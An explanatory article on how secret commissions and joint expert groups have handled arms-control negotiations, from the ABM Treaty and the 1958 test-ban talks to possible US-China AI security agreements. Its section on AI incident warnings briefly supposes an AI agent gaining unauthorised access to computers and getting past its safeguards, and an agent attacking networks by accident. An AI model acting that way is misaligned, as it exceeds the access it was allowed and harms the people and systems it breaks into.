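# Classified commissions and shared working groups for negotiating AI security agreements

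## What are classified commissions and shared working groups?

Classified commissions and shared working groups are closed bodies in which governments prepare, negotiate and supervise agreements about dangerous technology. Members of a classified commission hold security clearances, and its evidence, proceedings or findings are secret by law. In a shared working group, officials or experts from two or more states, often rivals, work on a defined technical problem and report to their governments. During the Cold War, states used such bodies to deal with missile defences, nuclear tests and the export of reactor technology.

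Artificial intelligence has made the subject topical again. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The talks could lead to AI security agreements, which are binding or non-binding commitments between states on dangerous AI capabilities.

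### Four kinds of body

A national panel of cleared advisers reads one government's secrets and advises that government on what to propose abroad, usually before talks begin. In early 1946, for example, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal drew up a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Because no foreigners sit on such a panel, its members can speak freely, but they have to guess what a rival would accept.

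In a technical working group that precedes a treaty, members from several states try to agree on facts while their governments still disagree on policy. For instance, the Group of Scientific Experts began work in 1976 on exchanging seismic data to detect underground nuclear explosions, twenty years before states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

Working groups also do smaller jobs in the middle of a negotiation. Between 21 November and 21 December 1972, a joint working group of American and Soviet arms control delegates negotiated the founding memorandum of a new commission, according to a chronology in US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) files, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*. The CIA's *First Meeting of 'Joint SCC Working Group'* records their opening session. The Soviet delegate, Smolin, asked his questions about the American draft one paragraph at a time so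 that he could give his delegation a clearer account of it. His American counterpart, Graybeal, explained that his side took the word "Regulations" in the treaty to mean what Americans would call a charter. Much of the work in such groups consists of making sure that both sides mean the same thing by a word.

A consultative commission is a standing joint body, created by an agreement, in which the parties settle questions of implementation and compliance. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited the United States' and the Soviet Union's defences against missiles. In Article XIII, the two governments promised to establish such a body, the Standing Consultative Commission, and to bring to it their doubts about each other's conduct.

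In a closed group of supplier states, countries that sell a sensitive technology agree on the terms of sale without the buyers present. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, formed such a group in London in 1975, after India had tested a nuclear device. They agreed that autumn on guidelines for nuclear exports, as William Burr recounts in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The guidelines were common policies that each government carried out for itself, and they had no force in international law.

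### Classification, clearance and verification

Classification is a government's formal decision to keep information secret because its release would harm national security. The United States has three levels, which a 2009 executive order defines by the harm an official expects from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background check, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see a file at that level, the person must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need that file for their job.

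Officials classify individual sentences as well as whole documents, so one page can contain both unclassified and secret text. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* reprints a presidential directive for the third review of the ABM Treaty. The directive's title, which announces instructions for the American delegation, is marked (U) for unclassified. The sentence of approval beneath it is marked (S) for secret, and the attached instructions begin with the marking "Secret—Entire text". The fact that the United States had a delegation with instructions was unclassified, but only cleared readers could see what the delegation wanted, above all the dismantling of Soviet radars at Krasnoyarsk and Gomel.

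A security clearance gives no right to read another government's secrets, so no member of a joint US-Chinese commission would be cleared for everything that might bear on a dispute. Each government decides what its own delegates may reveal. The ABM Treaty allowed for this by having the parties supply information to its commission "on a voluntary basis".

Verification is the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping a commitment. It typically works by detecting violations, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In the oldest method, which needs no cooperation, states use their own monitoring tools. Arms controllers call these tools national technical means, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) gives satellite reconnaissance as the standard example. Article XII of the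 ABM Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring tools or deliberately hiding things from them, but it did not require either side to change its existing building practices.

Satellites suited the ABM Treaty because it limited large objects that stood in the open. Each side could have at most a hundred launchers at a permitted site, and an analyst with good photographs could count them. A satellite image may show a data centre, but not what the chips inside are computing. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to find, and note that developers are learning to spread the training of one AI system over many sites. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards, which takes inspections, cameras or devices built into the hardware. A state has to consent to all of these, so an AI agreement would probably depend more on negotiated access than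 the ABM Treaty did, and give any joint commission more disputes to work through.

### Four things that can be secret

A commission may be called "secret" because governments conceal its existence, its proceedings (who proposed what and who objected), its evidence (such as intelligence reports, measurements and designs) or its results (the findings it reached or the rules it adopted). A government can decide separately whether to conceal each of these, and in practice the combinations vary a good deal.

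Anyone who read the ABM Treaty knew that the Standing Consultative Commission existed. Its proceedings were another matter. Under the *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* of 1973 the two sides met in private, and neither could publish the proceedings unless both Commissioners expressly consented. The minutes of a meeting in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 1974, the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), carried the classification Secret, and the agency released them about thirty years later. Negotiators drew a finer line in a later set of rules, the *Regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1997). Proceedings stayed private, but the parties could publish the texts of their agreements unless they decided otherwise. (The new rules depended on a memorandum that the United States never ratified, so they did not take effect.)

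The London suppliers began with more secrecy and later gave some of it up. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, authorised a secret diplomatic process to form the group and promised the French that its meetings would be "informal and confidential". The members agreed on their guidelines in 1975, but the public could not read them until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published them in 1978. The technical evidence used by Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers had included atomic secrets, but the State Department published their report within weeks because the plan could not work unless other governments read it.

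### What an AI security agreement could cover

Negotiators can choose from at least five possible commitments, each of which would require them to discuss facts their governments normally guard.

Incident warnings are the most modest, and the United States and China have already agreed in principle to set up a channel for them. The announced terms do not specify which incidents would justify a message or what it would contain, as InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each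 other. A useful warning would identify the system involved and describe how it got past its safeguards, which would reveal the sender's weak points to its rival. It might also disclose which hospital or power network was easy to enter and how the government found out.

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Two states might promise to guard the weights of their most capable models to an agreed standard, so that criminals or third countries cannot steal them. To compare standards, the negotiators would need to discuss where the weights are stored, which employees can access them, what past intrusions achieved and which attacks the defences would fail to stop. Each side would be discussing this with a delegation whose government is among the most likely to try to steal its weights. Scher and Thiergart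 see promise in keeping weights inside a closely monitored data centre, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Testing before release would require developers to check a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November 2026 that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). General methods are fairly easy to share, but test questions are harder because a serious test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains some of the knowledge it is meant to guard. Sharing scores also reveals how strong an unreleased model is. If one country wants to test the other's model, it needs some assurance that it is testing the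 real one, and the owner needs assurance that the weights will not leak. Scher and Thiergart discuss a technical remedy, a protected area of a chip that runs only code approved by both sides. They also warn that the science of testing is young, so a perfectly secure test might still miss the danger.

Limits on training would cap the computing power that anyone may use to create a single model. This commitment reaches furthest of the five into a country's industry. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which inspectors locate the AI chips, set aside facilities too weak for a large training run, and check what the rest are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its chips' work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors might check the register by repeating some of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust. Negotiators would therefore discuss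 the number and location of a country's chips, its suppliers, its training methods, and any commercial or military work that runs on the same machines. Small sites matter too, because several groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that many AI agreements could in principle be verified, given enough political will and access, but that most of their methods needed years of development.

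Restraint in cyber operations would be a promise to leave certain targets alone, or to keep AI agents from attacking them without a human decision. In a narrow precedent from 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Almost every fact relevant to such a promise is an intelligence secret. Each side knows of software flaws it has not reported, may already have access to the other's networks, and has its own ways of tracing an attack to its source. A government that accuses the other of breaking the agreement has to show how it knows. AI makes such disputes harder to settle, because the accused may answer that an agent acted by accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly distinguished unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate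 attacks that use AI in comments to VOA. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart without the developer's records.

Countries could make other promises too. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise is simple to state, but to check it, an inspector would have to look inside a rival's command system.

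### Three problems

Closed bodies may not work. The Standing Consultative Commission could not impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, so its success depended on whether the two governments wanted an answer. In the US government's public summary of the ABM Treaty, American officials claimed that whenever they had raised a question in the early years, the Soviet activity had stopped or further information had removed the concern. Yet by the treaty's third review, their successors were still trying to get two radars dismantled. Both accounts can be true because they concern different years and disputes. Judging such a body fairly requires looking at all its cases.

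Outsiders also cannot be sure whom a closed body serves. A body is captured when it regularly serves the firms, agencies or governments it should check, at the expense of its mandate. The London suppliers were exporters writing rules for their own trade. France joined on condition that the group decide by consensus and leave contracts already signed untouched, and in October 1975 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about the role of "crass business interests". This does not prove capture, since the guidelines did tighten the terms of sale and the West Germans would have stayed away without France. But an outsider who saw only the finished text could not have told whether it reflected a necessary compromise or a favour to the nuclear industry.

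Confidential negotiations can make outsiders distrust the results. Governments without a nuclear industry suspected the suppliers of running a "secret cartel", and in 1977 the members decided to let the IAEA publish the guidelines, largely to answer that suspicion. The State Department had been reluctant, partly because the guidelines lacked a rule that Washington by then wanted, which would have required buyers to place all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards. After publication, anyone could see that the rule was missing. The members' consultations over "sensitive cases", about how to apply the guidelines to an actual sale, remained confidential.

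## Why do rival states bargain in secret?

In 1918 US President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Governments now publish most of their treaties, but rivals still tend to work out the terms in private. One reason is that negotiators behave differently when their own public is listening. Another is that a government often has to reveal military or commercial secrets before a rival will believe its promises.

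### Negotiating in front of an audience

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, compared public and private negotiations in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose. In the model, voters do not know what their negotiator privately wants. If they can watch the talks, he has a reason to prove his loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a softer one would get a better deal. Compromise is easier in private because a hard line there would not prove his loyalty to voters. But he is also less accountable, because voters cannot tell whether he gave away more than he had to.

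Early offers in arms talks are especially easy to attack out of context. A delegate who suggests letting foreign inspectors into one data centre may only be finding out what the other side would give in return, but the evening news could portray him as opening the country's secrets to a rival.

Opening meetings to the public may not make the bargaining visible, either. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of the Council of the European Union between 1990 and 2019, argues that negotiators have reason to move sensitive subjects into informal breaks, such as lunch, as formal sessions open to the public. Delegates keep no minutes during these breaks, so opening the formal sessions could leave a less complete record than before.

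Secrecy can also hide a bad bargain. In Agranov and Tergiman's laboratory experiment, *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, participants competing for the favour of those in power used private channels to strike backroom deals. When all communication was public, the competition eased and the outcomes became more equal. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled a leader who faces a challenger at home and can trade a concession to a foreign power for a diplomatic visit. In their model, such trades become possible once the challenger cannot watch the negotiations, and they always benefit the foreign power.

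*Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), argues that private negotiations let governments strike deals that disadvantage those outside the talks. Washington and Beijing could do the same with AI, for instance by agreeing on security rules that only their own companies can afford to meet.

### Threats and promises made in private

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak or dishonest at home. Political scientists call this damage an audience cost, and many have held that it makes public threats believable, since a leader who risks it probably means what he says. On that view, a private threat gives the other side little reason to believe it, because the leader can back down without the public knowing.

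In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) pointed out that the leader being threatened has an audience too. A public threat stirs up that audience and makes giving way humiliating. A private threat is less credible, but the leader can give way unnoticed, so in Kurizaki's model of a crisis it can be as compelling as a public one. Suppose Washington discovered that a Chinese company was preparing a training run that an agreement prohibited. If the president announced this on television, Beijing might feel it had to defend the company. If an American delegate raised it in a closed commission, Beijing could cancel the run and call the cancellation a business decision.

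The weaker audience cost is still a drawback, but governments have other reasons to take private statements seriously. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Anne Sartori's argument that states are careful about bluffing because they need to protect their reputation in bargaining. The Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to push Western troops out of the city, provides some direct evidence. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning to compare Soviet statements with White House assessments of Soviet resolve in more than 18,000 documents. Private statements affected those assessments more than public ones did, and actions affected them more than either. The study covers only one government's view of one crisis, but it suggests that private statements can influence how a rival judges a state's resolve.

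A promise of restraint, such as a limit on AI training, is more demanding than a threat because it would have to hold for years. If the promise is secret, no newspaper or legislature can notice when a government breaks it, so only the other government can punish a breach, and only if it detects one.

### The trade-off between monitoring and security

Rival states would both save money if they both stopped arming. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and that states did most of this arming without agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman argue that states forgo such limits because they would have to admit inspectors, who would learn too much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could dispel this fear by letting its rival inspect whatever the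 rival liked.

Their model has two states, A and B. B promises not to arm, and in return A offers it better terms in their other disputes. If B cheats, it pays a cost k for an attempt that succeeds with probability λ, and A's monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. B will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and it is the most that A can use to reward B. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because A detects the attempt or because success reveals it. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. Better monitoring raises the left-hand side, so for any given temptation there is a minimum τ that deters B.

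There is also a limit to how much monitoring B can safely accept. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may notice how to attack the base, or how few other weapons it holds. The more A learns, the better it expects to do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the agreement. B foresees this and refuses the inspections. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if B can safely accept enough monitoring to deter it from cheating. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, which is what engineers try to achieve with information barriers, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

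The gap between the two limits depends on the weapon and the country. Warships are large and look different from civilian ships, so a rival's spies can often count them without inspectors. Cyber weapons are much harder to identify from outside. Inspectors would visit a few large plants to check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into warheads.

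### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods by examining how policymakers judged the temptation to cheat, their ability to detect cheating, and the dangers of inspection.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Many of the places that could have hidden weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal it, and the office responsible for hiding the programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether an inspection would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the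 obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without endangering the regime, but the recordings are not enough to establish this.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any under construction. Factories could switch quickly from civil to military aircraft, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because it was short of war material. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to discover the "bareness of the cupboard", since France was counting on British help against Germany.

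Improved satellites later made it possible to monitor missiles, as spies had monitored battleships. Coe and Vaynman credit them with the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, after a similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. But satellites could not keep track of the small, mobile missiles that the two sides abolished in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", until its own officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The Americans then proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The INF talks suggest that negotiators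 can sometimes reduce the trade-off by changing the inspection procedure.

The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused much less of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also had to judge the dangers of inspection largely from what officials said about them, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons may use spying as an excuse, as the Soviet generals apparently did. General hostility can also stop talks before monitoring comes up. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) treats whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all as the prior question. But hostility alone does not explain why the same governments limited battleships and not aircraft.

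### Sharing evidence that a rival has cheated

A government that has caught a rival cheating may not want to show how it knows. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence can incriminate the cheat, but it also lets others adapt to what it reveals. During international efforts to document war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs. Serbian leaders realised what outsiders could see and destroyed mass graves to scatter the evidence. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They kept quiet, even though they recognised that publicity would help other countries stop the programme.

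Publishing only the conclusion rarely solves the problem, because the details a government removes are often the ones that would convince a sceptic, and everyone knows the accuser has an interest in the conclusion.

Carnegie and Carson propose that an organisation receive the evidence in confidence, check it and announce its conclusions. The United States helped set up the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia but at first withheld intelligence from it. Once the tribunal adopted procedures to protect such material, American officials disclosed intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Carnegie and Carson also used interviews, archives and statistics to study trade disputes, foreign investment and nuclear proliferation. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information confidentially.

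Carnegie and Carson's most direct test of the theory concerns the IAEA. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they assembled data on the intelligence that states had given the agency and analysed all cases of nuclear proliferation. They report that stronger protection of intelligence led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. The effect on sharing follows closely from the theory. The effect on facilities is harder to isolate, because the agency was changing in other ways after it learned in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors.

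The arrangement depends on preventing leaks. After someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press in 2012, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned that the IAEA would lose technical and political credibility unless it vetted and handled outside information carefully. In the organisations that Carnegie and Carson studied, leaks were rare, partly because states briefed only a few chosen officials. This finding relies heavily on interviews with practitioners, who have some reason to speak well of their own security. One admitted that members expected a few states to hack some of his organisation's computers. Carnegie and Carson reply that the system still kept the information from everyone else, but that would do little to reassure the United States and China, since each would worry most about the other.

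Confidential evidence also gives an advantage to states with good intelligence services. By choosing what to send, they can influence whom the organisation investigates.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that two states would each gain 10 from mutual restraint. To deter cheating, each must accept inspections at level t = 0.6, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete access). Open inspections expose secrets, which harms the host by 20t, or 12 at the required level. This exceeds the gain of 10, so there is no deal. Inspections at t = 0.4 would reduce the harm to 8, but each side would then expect the other to cheat. If a confidential body does the inspecting and halves the exposure, the harm at t = 0.6 falls to 10t = 6. Each state then comes out 4 ahead, and a deal is possible.

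The deal can survive occasional leaks from the body. If a leak has probability p and brings the full cost of 12, the expected cost is 6 + 6p, which stays below 10 as long as p is less than two-thirds. If cheating were easier to hide and deterrence required t = 0.9, the expected cost would be 9 + 9p, and the deal would fail if p were greater than one in nine.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure is dangerous because the rival itself will use what it learns, and the example leaves this out. A joint commission would not halve that danger if its members reported everything they saw to their own governments. To do so, it would have to put a neutral staff between the two sides or show the inspectors less. Coe and Vaynman consider a neutral monitor promising in principle, but the infiltration of the teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust one.

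### When companies own the secrets

These theories mostly treat a state as a single actor that knows its own secrets and can decide to reveal them. In AI, private companies hold much of the information, including model weights, training methods and records of what went wrong. A government would have to get this information from them before offering any of it to a commission.

Carnegie and Carson describe a similar difficulty in a trade dispute over shipbuilding. South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its shipyards' input costs, saying this would help the shipyards' competitors. The Europeans could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real business secrets or hiding evidence against itself. An AI company could make the same claim about its training methods, and its own government might be no better able to judge it. The company would also suffer much of the harm from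 a leak, while everyone would benefit from an agreement.

Governments have some experience of overcoming reluctance to share confidential information, since WTO disputes can involve large amounts of confidential business data. Old data is also easier to share than new. Companies that would never discuss a model still in training might give an AI commission detailed accounts of last year's incidents. Those accounts would help the commission improve safeguards, but not enforce a limit on training, which requires current information.

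Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off between inspection and security where civilian firms run the sites, because inspectors there are less likely to come across military secrets. They use this to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. States might accept similar terms for commercial data centres with no military customers. However, civilian and military AI can use the same chips and models, much as civil and military aircraft once came from the same factories. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell the two kinds of AI apart, and what they saw would interest a rival's companies as well as its army.

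One assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model fits AI badly. They assume that when a state succeeds in arming, everyone knows at once, because the state will reveal its new power to get better terms. But a government whose AI system had found weaknesses in a rival's networks would do better to keep them secret, since the rival would repair any it learned about. Because success would no longer reveal the cheating, monitoring would have to catch more of the attempts, and so would probably expose more secrets.

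The private concessions in Kurizaki's theory are also easier to disrupt when companies are involved. Two governments can keep an accusation secret, but a company that has been attacked may have to tell its customers, and independent researchers may publish what they find. Beijing or Washington could then face public demands for a response before their delegates have met.

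## How did expert working groups prepare the nuclear test ban?

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed on a plan in seven weeks. A year later, a second group with several of the same members broke up after a dispute over seismographs and statistics, and governments did not sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996. Many of the records are now open, so historians can trace how the experts came to agree, what they disagreed about and what later groups did differently.

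### The Conference of Experts

Radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop, and called on the United States to do the same just as the Americans were about to begin their own series. President Eisenhower replied in April by proposing technical talks on how to monitor a ban. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report that the State Department sent his letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme. No one had settled what the United States would do if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted, which he did on 9 May.

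The Western panel had seven members, from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. Its chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a reputation for being neutral on a test ban. Of the other two Americans, Robert Bacher mildly favoured a ban and Ernest Lawrence opposed one. Lawrence directed the University of California Radiation Laboratory, whose Livermore branch designed nuclear weapons. He fell ill during the conference and died soon afterwards. The Eastern panel, led by the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, had scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The Soviet team also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who kept silent in the formal sessions but clearly had a large say in the Soviet position. The Americans brought only three fairly junior State Department officials.

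The experts had to determine only how a control system could detect nuclear explosions and how well it would work. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, told reporters that the Americans had a "purely scientific technical job" and would probably need no political guidance. The Soviet delegates first tried to make the conference commit governments to a ban if the conference succeeded. Scoville, who had advised the Western delegation, recalled in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that after two days of argument the Soviet delegates asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way.

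The two sides agreed fairly easily to detect explosions in the air or at sea by listening for pressure waves and radio signals. They argued for longer about whether aircraft should collect radioactive dust, because the Soviets feared spying. An explosion deep underground may produce only seismic waves, as thousands of earthquakes do each year. To tell them apart, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every seismograph should record a first movement away from it, whereas an earthquake usually pulls the ground inward in some directions. The method works only if several stations record that first small movement clearly. In 1958 the experts had measurements from just one deep underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier, which released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons).

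Fedorov proposed a network of 100 to 110 stations. The Western scientists estimated that it would identify 5% of one-kiloton underground explosions, half of five-kiloton ones and 90% of twenty-kiloton ones. Two American physicists, Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, then calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations. Their method required clear first movements at five stations. Fedorov indicated that his government would not accept such a large network. On 5 August Sir William Penney, the leading British scientist, proposed a system in between, which used the Americans' method but aimed at five-kiloton explosions.

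The smallest explosion the network had to detect depended on how much secret testing a government was willing to risk, and seismologists could not settle that. Fisk tried hard to find out whether Washington considered the risk in Penney's system acceptable, but he never got an assurance. After three informal, unrecorded meetings, the two sides agreed on 11 August to recommend a system much like Penney's.

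The network would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, with about thirty people at each post. The experts expected it to have a good chance of identifying explosions of one kiloton or more in the air or the open ocean. It would also recognise about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton underground explosion, leaving between 20 and 100 events a year that might be either earthquakes or explosions. The experts wrote that the international control organisation "can send an inspection group" to the site of such an event, but they did not explain who would decide to send one.

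Scoville thought the Soviets had made major concessions by accepting inspections, sampling flights and, by his estimate, 15 to 20 posts on their own territory. They had also pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which would have made little sense if they planned to cheat. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that they did, but Scoville reported that every Western delegate he discussed the suspicion with had dropped it.

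### The surprise attack talks

Governments tried the same format again in November 1958, when experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. Khrushchev had suggested the meeting in July and Washington had accepted, but according to Jacobson and Stein, the two governments were "hopelessly at odds" over what kind of meeting it was.

American officials wanted a technical study of inspection. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) described its own work as preparation for "discussions (not negotiations)". The Soviet government wanted practical recommendations tied to steps towards disarmament, and a Soviet statement in CIA files calls the study of surprise attack useless without them. American planners tried to write an agenda that left the disagreement open. Minshull, in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, proposed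 a footnote under which it was "not essential" for the delegations to agree on what a control system should watch, as long as each could discuss the weapons that interested it. (James Killian was Eisenhower's science adviser.)

The delegations discussed different things. William Foster, who led the American team, reported that the Soviet experts broadly believed an attacker would have to mass ground troops first. According to a State Department record of Foster's account, Generals Gruenther and Smith suspected that this was a way of avoiding missile inspections. The conference ended in December without an agreed report. The test-ban experts had also disagreed about politics, but they had all been trying to detect the same thing, so one side could answer the other's estimate with a better one.

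### New data and the big hole

Diplomats began negotiating a test ban on 31 October 1958. Earlier that month the United States had hurried through a last series of tests, Hardtack II. Two of its underground explosions, Logan and Blanca, produced seismic records good enough to check the Geneva network's capabilities, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical issues in a comprehensive test ban. American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signals, which meant that more earthquakes were as strong as a given explosion than they had thought. The first movement was also harder to pick out from background noise than they had assumed. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the network would identify 90% of events only from about twenty kilotons upwards, rather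 than five kilotons.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk had already told senior officials the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. But the data were American, and they came at a convenient time for Americans who opposed a ban. In *Letter From Herter to Killian*, Herter, who would soon succeed Dulles, acknowledged that the Soviets were "very suspicious of our motives" and that much of the world thought Washington wanted to prevent an agreement. He hoped to ease the suspicion by giving the Soviets an American panel's first findings on how to repair the network.

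Killian had appointed this panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes its task as improving the network without adding manned posts. In March the panel recommended increasing each post's seismometers from 10 to 100. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which it expected to identify 98% of one-kiloton events. The panel also wanted far more research. American seismologists had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national funding, and the panel outlined improvements costing about $18 million a year.

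By then RAND physicists had found a possible way to cheat. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks it, sending out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb goes off in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls may be low enough for the rock to spring back into shape, and the wave is much weaker. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one kiloton. The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten more likely. In *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, Berkner reported the panel's view that only experiments could show the real figure, and that these would probably have to include nuclear explosions.

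### The failed talks of 1959

The Soviet Union resisted discussing the Hardtack data for most of 1959 but then agreed to a new meeting, Technical Working Group 2, which took place in November and December. This time the two sides did not quite agree on the question they were there to answer. The American scientists had instructions to update the 1958 estimates, while Fedorov wanted to defend them and treated the Conference of Experts' report almost as a binding contract. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) uses the verbatim records to reconstruct the arguments that followed.

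The first dispute was over instruments. The Americans had recorded the explosions with a standard seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff. The Soviets said that it did not match the 1958 specification and that the data were therefore irrelevant. In the second week, the delegates discovered that the English and Russian texts of the specification differed. The only American scientist at the Conference of Experts who spoke fluent Russian had gone home before the others finished the text.

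They also disagreed about which measurements to count. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth tends to weaken seismic waves. The Americans insisted on using everything. From the same explosion, Blanca, they calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1. For an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons, the two sides proposed these formulas for the magnitude M:

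American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At one kiloton log Y is zero, so the formulas give 3.65 and 4.2. Even this small gap greatly changes the number of earthquakes counted, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets' final figure was 3,000, and the experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000.

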